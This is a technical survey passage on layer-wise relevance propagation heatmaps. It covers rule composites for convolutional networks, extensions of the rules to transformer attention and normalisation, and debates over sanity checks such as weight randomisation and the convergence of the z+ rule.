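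To provide the reporting that Sarpong and Commey ask for, a study of a convolutional network would have to state which rule and parameters it used for each layer, how it handled pooling and additions, and whether the program merged batch normalisation before applying LRP. Saying only that the heatmap "uses LRP" doesn't give the reader these details.

### Software

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* notes that assigning different rules to different layers makes LRP harder to implement. However, a tutorial hosted by TU Berlin shows that one general formula covers LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ.

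Zennit, a library for PyTorch, provides ready-made composites. One of these, EpsilonPlusFlat, uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule in the convolutions and the flat rule at the input. The documentation demonstrates it on VGG and ResNet. The library also provides canonizers, which merge batch normalisation and make residual additions visible. Pahde and colleagues used Zennit for their experiments.

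To compare LRP variants, Kohlbrenner and colleagues explained VGG-16 with iNNvestigate, a library for Keras and TensorFlow, and CaffeNet with the LRP Toolbox. Both tools implement these variants. In Captum, the user builds a composite by assigning the rules explicitly.

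## Extending the rules to transformers

The composites for convolutional networks are designed for networks in which almost every layer is a weighted sum with fixed weights. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers, also recomputes some of its weights for each input and rescales activations by their spread. Gradient × input gives the wrong total relevance for both operations, so LRP needs additional rules.

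### Tokens, attention and normalisation

A transformer works on a list of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. In a text, a token is a word or part of a word. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token with a linear layer. ViT-B-16, which several of the tests below use, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by 768 numbers. Many vision transformers add a class token, which gathers information from the patches. The last layer computes the logits from this token.

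Tokens exchange information through attention. Linear layers compute a query, a key and a value from each token. To update a token with query $q$, the network compares $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token $i$, turns the resulting matching scores $s_i$ into weights with a softmax, and averages the values $v_i$:

$$s_i = \frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{i'}}},\qquad y = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

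Here $d$ is the length of the query. The weights $p_i$ are positive and add up to 1, and they are largest for the tokens whose keys best match the query. A residual connection adds the attention output to the token. A small network then processes each token separately, usually with the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a token on a common scale. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

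$$y_j = \frac{x_j - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. Unlike batch normalisation, it calculates the mean and variance from the token itself, so one can't merge it into a neighbouring layer.

### Totals that double or vanish

When both factors of a product $ab$ depend on the input, gradient × input assigns $ab$ to $a$, because the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$. It likewise assigns $ab$ to $b$. If the factors are 3 and 2, each receives 6, so the total is 12 for an output of 6.

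Normalisation has the opposite effect. If multiplying all inputs by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, then the score has no slope in that direction, which means that

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

For example, dividing the inputs 3 and 4 by their length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8. If the score is the first output, gradient × input assigns 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second, so the relevances sum to zero although the score is 0.6.

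The constant $\delta$ in layer normalisation prevents relevance from cancelling exactly, but typically very little survives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the surviving fraction is $\delta/(\mathrm{Var}[x] + \delta)$. With a variance of 1 and a typical $\delta$ of 0.000001, this is about one millionth.

Attention combines products with a softmax, and the total relevance that gradient × input assigns can be above or below the output. Suppose a token has the query 1 and attends to two tokens with keys 1.10 and 0 and values 4 and 8, all single numbers. The softmax turns the matching scores, 1.10 and 0, into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Gradient × input assigns 3 and 2 to the two values, which already accounts for the whole output. It also assigns −0.82 to the query and −0.82 to the first key, because increasing either would move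 weight from the 8 to the 4. The total is therefore 3.35. Ali and colleagues show that, for centred inputs, the error depends on twice the covariance between the matching scores and the tokens being averaged. This covariance will rarely be zero, since the scores are computed from those same tokens.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues propose to treat the attention weights $p_i$ and the denominator of the normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Attention then becomes a linear layer with weights $p_i$, and LRP-0 applies:

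$$R_{v_i} = \frac{p_i v_i}{\sum_{i'} p_{i'} v_{i'}}\,R_y.$$

In the attention example, the two values receive relevance 3 and 2, and the query and keys receive none. In the normalisation example, the length stays fixed at 5, so the first input receives 0.6 and the second 0. Subtracting the mean is a linear step, so it needs no special treatment. To implement these rules, a programmer only has to exclude the attention weights and the denominators from differentiation, then compute gradient × input as usual.

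The drawback is that the heatmap does not show why a token attended where it did. If a patch matters only because it directs attention to another patch, this rule assigns it no relevance for doing so. The treatment of gates in EfficientNet has the same limitation.

Ali and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, mostly of text. Their image test used handwritten digits divided into small regions, which a graph transformer treats as connected nodes. For these digits, the sums of the gradient × input relevances were almost anticorrelated with the scores. With the new rules, the sums followed the scores closely.

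They then added the parts of each input back in order of relevance and averaged the probability of the correct class.

| Rules | Digits | Sentences from film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.942 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.942 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Constant normalising factor | 0.947 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation. Holding the attention weights constant as well adds 0.001 on the digits and the film reviews and 0.015 on the tweets. Gradient × input already scored 0.942 on the digits, so a method can rank regions well even when its totals are badly wrong.

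*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that these early implementations applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not to the activation functions of the small networks between them. This matters for a GELU, though not for a ReLU. At an input of −1, the GELU outputs −0.16 and has a slope of −0.08, so gradient × input gives the input a relevance of +0.08, which has the wrong sign. The identity rule fixes this by passing a neuron's whole relevance, here −0.16, through the activation function unchanged.

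### Sending relevance through the softmax

*AttnLRP* keeps the constant normalising factor but also passes relevance to the queries and keys. It starts with the product of weights and values, and corrects the doubling by giving each factor half:

$$R_{p_i} = R_{v_i} = \frac{p_i v_i}{2\sum_{i'} p_{i'} v_{i'}}\,R_y.$$

When the values are lists of numbers, the relevance of $p_i$ is the sum over all entries. The next step passes the relevance of the weights back to the matching scores:

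$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_{i'} R_{p_{i'}}\Big).$$

This formula is a Taylor expansion of the softmax at the actual input, which amounts to gradient × input for that operation. In the example, the two values receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the two weights. The first matching score then receives −0.41, which the query and the first key share equally, and the second receives 0. The tokens therefore keep 2.5 − 0.41 = 2.09 of the original 5. The remaining 2.91 goes to the constant term of the expansion, which acts as a bias.

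*AttnLRP* defends this loss on the grounds that a softmax with $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ for each when all of them are zero, so part of its output is independent of the inputs, like a neuron's bias. Normalisation returns zero for zero inputs, so the paper gives it no bias term and expands it around zero. Expanding normalisation at the actual input would assign almost all the relevance to a bias. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't part of deep Taylor decomposition, which would permit either reference point for either operation.

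Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance causes a different problem, numerical instability. Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers used the identity rule and passed the relevance of each attention weight directly to its matching score. A score can be close to zero because its positive and negative terms cancel, but it can still receive relevance because its attention weight is positive. The next step distributes that relevance in proportion to the terms, which means dividing by the score. In a test on a passage about Mount Everest, relevances under the identity rule reached magnitudes of about 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

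### Results for images and language

*AttnLRP* uses a deletion test to compare the rules on ViT-B-16 and ImageNet. The score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant patches first and one for removing the most relevant first, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Score on ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
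| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Constant attention weights, LRP-ε | 2.53 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Constant attention weights, LRP-γ | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, LRP-γ | 6.19 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by repeatedly hiding parts of the image, which takes far more computation than LRP.

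For this vision transformer, the rule for the linear layers mattered much more than the new rules for the softmax and products. Replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ in the linear layers raised the score by 3.53, while the new rules added only 0.13. Transformers therefore also have noisy gradients, and favouring positive contributions reduces the noise, as in earlier networks. *AttnLRP* reports that users still have to tune γ for vision transformers.

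The softmax rule made a larger difference for language models. Their explanations showed no visible noise, so LRP-ε was used throughout. On LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 for classifying film reviews and 10.93 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 when attention weights were treated as constant. When Mixtral 8x7b answered questions about a text, the token AttnLRP rated most relevant lay inside the correct answer in 96 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for constant attention weights. For Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94 and 91 percent.

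*AttnLRP* attributes the large gap for Mixtral to the model's design, which uses additional softmaxes to choose among specialised subnetworks and multiplies activations inside them. But AtMan, which suppresses one token at a time in the attention layers, matched the whole answer span in Mixtral better than AttnLRP did, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

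Most LRP software attaches its rules to named layers, so it misses the many operations that transformer code performs outside them. Software for AttnLRP therefore includes a modified copy of each architecture it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids the need for these copies with DynamicLRP, which works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that a program keeps to calculate gradients.

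The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both terms, so the graph does not store $a$ or $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder for the missing values, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It then follows the graph towards the input until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate $a$ and $b$, divides the relevance, and carries the shares down the path it has already searched. DynamicLRP needed 224 promises to process the graph of ViT-B-16, which contains 779 operations.

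Working at this level doesn't settle which rule is right. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. If a residual connection adds 3 and −2, the two branches receive 60 and 40 percent of the relevance, with the same sign. This rule is stable, but like the rule that Bach and colleagues rejected in 2015, it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

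On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test with 1,000 images, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP (9.7 images per second versus 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes versus 0.96). Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax in this test and passed relevance only through the last product in each attention layer, so the tie is consistent with the earlier finding that the softmax rule matters little for this model. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit's LRP scored 1.69.

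These image results need some caution because the paper is inconsistent about which dataset goes with which model. The text pairs the vision transformer with ImageNette (a small selection of ImageNet classes) and VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, but the table captions reverse the pairs.

For questions about a text, the token with the highest relevance fell inside the correct answer in 93.7 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1 percent for Flan-T5-large. Lee and Millan Arias compare these results with AttnLRP's 94 percent, but the comparison is rough because that figure comes from the larger Flan-T5-XL.

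Lee and Millan Arias also found that their 47 rules cover 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, including every operation in ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The program can therefore run on very different architectures, but they measured faithfulness on only four, so it's unclear whether the heatmaps are good for the rest.

### Relevance for positions

Attention alone does not account for token order, so many transformers add a position vector to each token at the input, while others rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP lose the relevance of this positional information. For example, if an entry of a token is 4, with 3 coming from the patch and 1 from its position, LRP-0 assigns a quarter of the entry's relevance to the position. A heatmap that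 shows only the patch's share omits that quarter.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on how the input is defined. Ali and colleagues measure relevance on the tokens after adding the position, so their totals include it. Bakish and colleagues treat the position as a separate input. When position is encoded by rotations, they collect its relevance in every layer. For each token, they then add only the positive shares of position and content, so the final heatmap need not add up to the score either.

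They tested the method on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, the model kept its accuracy better than with AttnLRP, by 3.97 points on average for the predicted class. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, AttnLRP was ahead in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. The heatmaps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better. For the largest model, the overlap rose from 50.1 to 51.4 percent.

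This pattern fits a heatmap that covers more of the object but doesn't identify the decisive patches more reliably. Bakish and colleagues observe that AttnLRP concentrates relevance on a few patches, while positional relevance spreads across the whole object.

In language models, positional relevance alone performed about as well as AttnLRP. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMa 3-8B, it scored 0.374 when tokens were added in order of relevance, compared with 0.365 for AttnLRP and 0.377 for the combination. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries an important signal of its own. But the positional share in this model comes from the relevance of the queries and keys, which also contain the tokens' content, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate position from content.

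### Vision transformers that change resolution

Newer vision transformers combine attention with ideas from convolutional networks. Swin, for instance, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reduces such designs to four kinds of operation. It applies LRP-γ to linear maps, holds one factor constant in products, and holds the denominator or gate constant in normalisations and gates. When an operation only moves numbers around, their relevance moves with them. Merging four patches, for example, means placing their numbers in one list and applying a linear map, so it needs no rule of its own.

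They compared their method with AttnLRP on five such models, without adding rules for the new operations to AttnLRP. The table shows the total relevance at the pixels as a fraction of the logit, followed by the share of 100 images in which the most relevant pixel lay on the object.

| Model | Total, AttnLRP | Total, HiLRP | Peak on object, AttnLRP | Peak on object, HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
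| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The zeros follow from the algebra of normalisation. If even one normalisation layer lacks its rule, the relevances cancel, and the program gives no error message. The heatmap still has a highest point, often on the object, so testing where that point falls won't reveal the fault. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a check that stops the program when it reaches a normalisation layer without a rule.

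Their own totals are also far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, 87 percent of the logit is missing by the time relevance reaches the pixels. They attribute the deviation to LRP-γ in the convolutions and the patch layer, and claim exact conservation only for the tokens. The comparison shows how AttnLRP performs on an architecture it wasn't designed for, but not how it would perform with the missing rules added.

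### Disagreements about the softmax, products and tests

The main dispute over these methods is about the relevance that the softmax absorbs. Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, while treating the attention weights as constant retained 82%. They regard this as a reason to hold the weights constant, although AttnLRP's rule located objects better on ViT-B. *AttnLRP* attributes the missing relevance to a bias and judges the rules by deletion tests, in which its own rule did better. The two papers largely agree on how the rules behave but disagree on whether to judge them by conservation or by performance.

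Another problem with dividing a product's relevance equally among its factors is that the result depends on the order of calculation. *AttnLRP* derives equal shares for any number of factors, so each factor of $abc$ would receive a third. If a program computes $ab$ first and then multiplies by $c$, the same rule gives $c$ half and $a$ and $b$ a quarter each. This matters for linear attention, which omits the softmax and can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. Multiplying queries and keys first gives the attended tokens three quarters of the relevance through their keys and values. Multiplying keys and values first gives them half, although the output is the same.

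Comparisons by researchers outside the group that developed LRP don't rank the methods consistently. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the pixel AttnLRP rated most relevant lay on the object more often than HiLRP's for ViT-B (0.78 against 0.70) but less often for DeiT-B (0.84 against 0.90). *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from ImageNet photographs and obtained scores of 0.340 for LRP, 0.269 for attention rollout, 0.369 for AGCAM and 0.382 for its own method, BiCAM. Its results don't specify which LRP variant was used, and the choice of variant more than doubled the score in *AttnLRP*'s test on ViT-B-16.

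The papers also disagree about the tests. Nishankar and colleagues consider Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure based on masking parts of the image, useless for these models. Across 118 combinations of model and method, its averages ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by 0.23. They attribute this to the models' robustness, since hiding one important region barely changes the logit. However, *AttnLRP*'s deletion test, which replaces more and more patches, separated the methods clearly on ViT-B-16. As an alternative to Faithfulness Correlation, Nishankar and colleagues compared heatmaps with estimated Shapley values on 50 images. On a small Swin model, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08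 for Grad-CAM.

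## Whether the heatmap depends on the class and the whole network

A heatmap that explains why a network chose "cat" should differ from one that shows the evidence for "dog". It should also change when the weights behind the decision change. Researchers can check both without knowing the correct heatmap. Several relevance propagation methods fail these checks, most clearly the z⁺-rule applied at every layer.

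### Randomising the weights

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, with no classifier or training involved. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that its output can look strikingly like the heatmaps of some explanation methods. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may therefore attribute it to the network when it comes from the photograph alone.

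The parameter-randomisation check compares heatmaps before and after random weights replace the trained ones. The cascading version starts at the output and randomises one more layer or block at each step, until no trained weights remain. The independent version randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in the randomised weights.

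The check used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks that classify digits and clothing. The similarity measures included rank correlation, which shows whether two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at matching positions and equals 1 for identical images.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when layers were randomised, as they should. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Its heatmaps did not change, however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later traced part of this result to a bug that kept the heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, Guided Backprop still failed because its heatmaps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

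After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of Inception v3, the shape of the bird remained visible in the heatmaps from gradient × input and integrated gradients. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new relevances also stayed high, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The bird stays visible because the image itself is a factor in gradient × input. When a handwritten digit has a background of zeros, every background pixel receives zero relevance, so even a random gradient produces a picture of the digit. The same applies to LRP-0, which equals gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases.

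Convolutions can also produce outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum. In a uniform region, neighbouring neurons are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons differs, so the gradient does too.

Their second check randomises the training labels. The network memorised these labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on the training data but doing no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap of a CT scan looked the same after training on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would explain nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis. On handwritten digits, gradients changed substantially, but gradient × input and integrated gradients changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still easy to see.

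### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues tested the z⁺-rule, which Adebayo and colleagues had not, and found an algebraic reason for its failure. The rule passes relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix. Each column of the matrix lists the shares of one upper-layer neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. These shares are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose that two output neurons stand for "cat" and "dog", that every layer has two neurons, and that every layer divides relevance in the same proportions. The matrices for one, two and three layers are then

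$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & 0.52\\ 0.39 & 0.48\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.583 & 0.556\\ 0.417 & 0.444\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left column is the heatmap for "cat" and the right column is the heatmap for "dog". With one layer, the first pixel matters more for "cat" and the second for "dog". With two layers, both heatmaps favour the first pixel. The gap between the columns shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09 to 0.027. After 13 layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG-16, it would be about 0.00000016.

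The columns get closer to each other because each new column is a weighted average of the old ones. Sixt and colleagues prove a more general result for matrices that differ from layer to layer and whose columns need not add up to 1. If the sequence of non-negative matrices has a limit, and this limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles to each other, then the product of the matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column $c$. Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of $c$, so choosing another class changes only the overall magnitude of the heatmap, or reverses its sign if the logit is negative. Software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in magnitude.

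The theorem concerns an infinite product, so how well it applies to real networks depends on how fast the columns converge. Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. When the matrices were non-negative, the columns of their product converged exponentially, and after seven multiplications their directions were too close for a computer to distinguish.

Convolutions slow this convergence. Neurons at distant positions share no inputs, so their columns are at right angles, a case the theorem excludes. With 1 by 1 filters, the columns converge separately at each position. Filters of 3 by 3 overlap, so over several layers the columns for distant positions also converge with each other.

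Negative entries can prevent convergence, which is why LRP-0 keeps the classes apart. In the small network from the section on LRP, LRP-0 divides the first hidden neuron's relevance in the proportions 2 and −1, and the second's in the proportions 1/3 and 2/3. If three layers in a row used these proportions, the gap between the columns would grow from 1.67 after one layer to 2.78 after two and 4.63 after three. With the z⁺-rule, the first neuron's proportions become 1 and 0, and the gap would shrink from 0.67 to 0.44 to 0.30.

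### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Sixt and colleagues tested these predictions on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a small six-layer network. The first test compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. For the methods that converge, the SSIM of the two heatmaps was very close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

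They also repeated the cascading randomisation. Random weights in the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, so they compared the original heatmap with both the new one and its inverse and kept the higher similarity. The methods fell into the same two groups, one of which produced similar heatmaps even when some of the convolutional layers were random.

Neither test shows where in the network the information disappears. To find this out, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevances of an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so the lower layers no longer reflect what came from above. Five random vectors per photograph gave 1,000 such paths.

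| Method | Treatment of negative values in the backward pass | Do random vectors converge? |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule | none occur | yes, among the fastest |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | kept, but positive values outweigh them | yes |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | kept, with more weight | largely on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| PatternAttribution | kept, with learned patterns multiplying the weights | yes, more slowly |
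| Guided Backprop | set to zero at each ReLU | yes |
| LRP-0 | kept | no |
| DeepLIFT | positive and negative relevance mix | no |
| DeepLIFT without the mixing | kept separate | yes |

Every converging method reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. For the z⁺-rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so convergence does not require a very deep network. Increasing α and β reduced convergence on VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisier.

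Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed the test. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns negative relevance from above into positive relevance below, and vice versa. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that positive relevance travelled only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. Each of the two chains then behaves like a product of non-negative matrices, and the modified method converged as they predicted. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed only the supposed cause.

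The evidence is weaker for some of the other methods. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues could not prove convergence and relied on measurements of a single set of learned patterns. Guided Backprop applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a matrix product. Its failure therefore needs another explanation.

In convolutional layers, the cosine compares the vectors at each position separately. A value near 1 therefore means that later layers do not affect the relative relevance of the features at one position, but the division of relevance among positions can still depend on the class.

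Sixt and colleagues suggest reasons why hardly anyone had noticed the fault. Most test photographs show a single labelled object, and when a heatmap looks odd, it is easy to blame the network rather than the method. The fault may also matter little in some applications, such as brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and no competing object is present.

### Changing the question and changing the answer

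The CLEVR-XAI work seemed to contradict this account. It had found that z⁺-rule heatmaps located the right objects well in its question-answering network, and suggested that convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly. For 1,000 examples, they compared the z⁺-rule heatmap for the correct answer with two others. One was for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and the other was for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene.

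The heatmap for the wrong answer looked the same as the original, but changing the question made other objects stand out. Pixels went from almost no relevance to almost the maximum about ten times as often when the question changed as when the answer did. The heatmap thus highlights the right object without giving information about the answer.

Sixt and Landgraf attribute the difference to the network's design. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 by 8 grid of positions. The next stage forms all 4,096 pairs of positions and attaches the encoded question to each pair. Positions that match the question activate the following neurons more strongly, and the z⁺-rule divides relevance in proportion to such contributions. The question therefore influences the heatmap through the forward pass, whereas the choice of answer enters only at the output.

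The heatmaps highlight the same place because both answers concern the same object. This doesn't explain why they should agree in every detail, since an edge that counts for a cube ought to count against a sphere. Sixt and Landgraf also warn that if someone retrained only the final layers for a new task, or altered the network to output "sphere" for every cube, the heatmap would not show the change.

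### What composites and subtraction can restore

Composites partly address the criticism because the rules they use in the fully connected layers keep the relevance for different classes distinct. Measurements by Pahde and colleagues on VGG-16 confirm this.

Sixt and colleagues also tested composites that use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutions. When they randomised VGG-16, the heatmaps changed, but mostly in how strong each region was. Convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutions. The fully connected layers can therefore shift relevance from the cat's side of the photograph to the dog's, but they have almost no influence on which details stand out within the dog.

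Composites helped less on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer. The network averages over a 7-by-7 grid just before that layer, so the gradient it sends back is the same at every position. A few 3-by-3 convolutions can connect all the positions on such a small grid, and the heatmaps converge across the whole image. A composite that distinguishes classes in one architecture may therefore fail to do so in another.

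Another remedy is to subtract one heatmap from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed contrastive LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). It computes one heatmap for the chosen class and a second for an opposite concept, then keeps the positive part of the difference. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) describes one version, which represents the opposite concept by spreading the chosen class's score evenly over all the other classes.

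For the three-layer matrix, the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are (0.583, 0.417) and (0.556, 0.444). Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.027 for the first pixel and −0.027 for the second, so the contrastive heatmap for "cat" puts all its positive relevance on the first pixel. This difference between the classes is real but small, and it shrinks further with every layer. Rescaling the heatmap for display makes the difference look decisive.

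Sixt and colleagues accept that subtraction increases class sensitivity but consider the underlying convergence unresolved. Gu, Yang and Tresp themselves report that explanations for similar classes remain similar. *EVO-LRP* (2025), which searches automatically for good LRP settings, still subtracts a heatmap for all classes from the heatmap for one class to remove the background they share.

### What the randomisation check measures

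Several developers of LRP have questioned the randomisation check. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) start by noting that Guided Backprop and several LRP variants do badly in the check. Yet these methods clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the most relevant regions and measured how far the prediction fell.

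Part of the reason lies in the similarity measure. For two heatmaps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $C$ is a small constant. For two identical patches the factor is 1. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get almost the best possible result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results in the check may partly reflect this.

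Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct heatmap should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. The network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which stay as trained, and $g$ is the upper layers. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so the pixel's relevance should be low both before and after randomization.

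To illustrate this, they randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 and computed heatmaps with a composite. Facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick remained prominent, in some places with negative relevance, while grass and the surface of a lake remained irrelevant. An explanation of the activations at layer 12 alone showed much of the same pattern.

Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34, the logits before and after remained clearly correlated, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. Using LRP, they found that the relevance passing through the randomised layer changed strongly, while the relevance bypassing it barely changed and the total looked much the same. They regard the similar total as correct because the network's output had changed little.

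Their last argument is about the size of the activations. Suppose a neuron with randomised weights receives equally many large and small activations, and the large ones are at least ten times the small ones. If the total contribution of the large ones is positive, then by their theorem the chance that the small ones together contribute more is at most about 3 percent. Regions with strong activations in the trained layers therefore tend to dominate the heatmap, whatever random weights the layers above have.

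Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a heatmap should change with the network, but they recommend using the check only to establish whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Other studies also suggest that the check has limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided Backprop passed the check on these tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how one draws the random weights.

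The check is still popular. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for its own method and treats this as evidence that the heatmap highlights the regions the model uses. If Binder and colleagues are right, low similarity shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way.

These objections only slightly weaken the case against the z⁺-rule. The test with a random class uses no random weights, so it doesn't depend on an implausible network. Pixels that $\phi$ ignores should indeed be irrelevant for every class, but this explains only why heatmaps share a background, not why they match almost completely. The experiment on VGG-16 also used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, so it supports composites rather than the z⁺-rule in every layer.

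### Alignment with the input

Rank-one convergence does not explain why Guided Backprop also fails, or why such different methods all produce clean pictures of the object. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a common explanation. The z⁺-rule, Guided Backprop and a related method, RectGrad, all discard some of the negative terms in the backward pass. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes the result resemble the input.

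In a single layer, a ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weight vector is within 90 degrees of the input. The gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by a positive or negative number from the layers above. Suppose four active neurons have weight vectors of equal length at angles of 67.5, 22.5, −22.5 and −67.5 degrees to the input, and the numbers from above are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The gradient is then at a right angle to the input. If the rule drops the two negative terms, the remaining sum is 45 degrees from the input. If all four numbers were 1, the sum would point exactly along the input.

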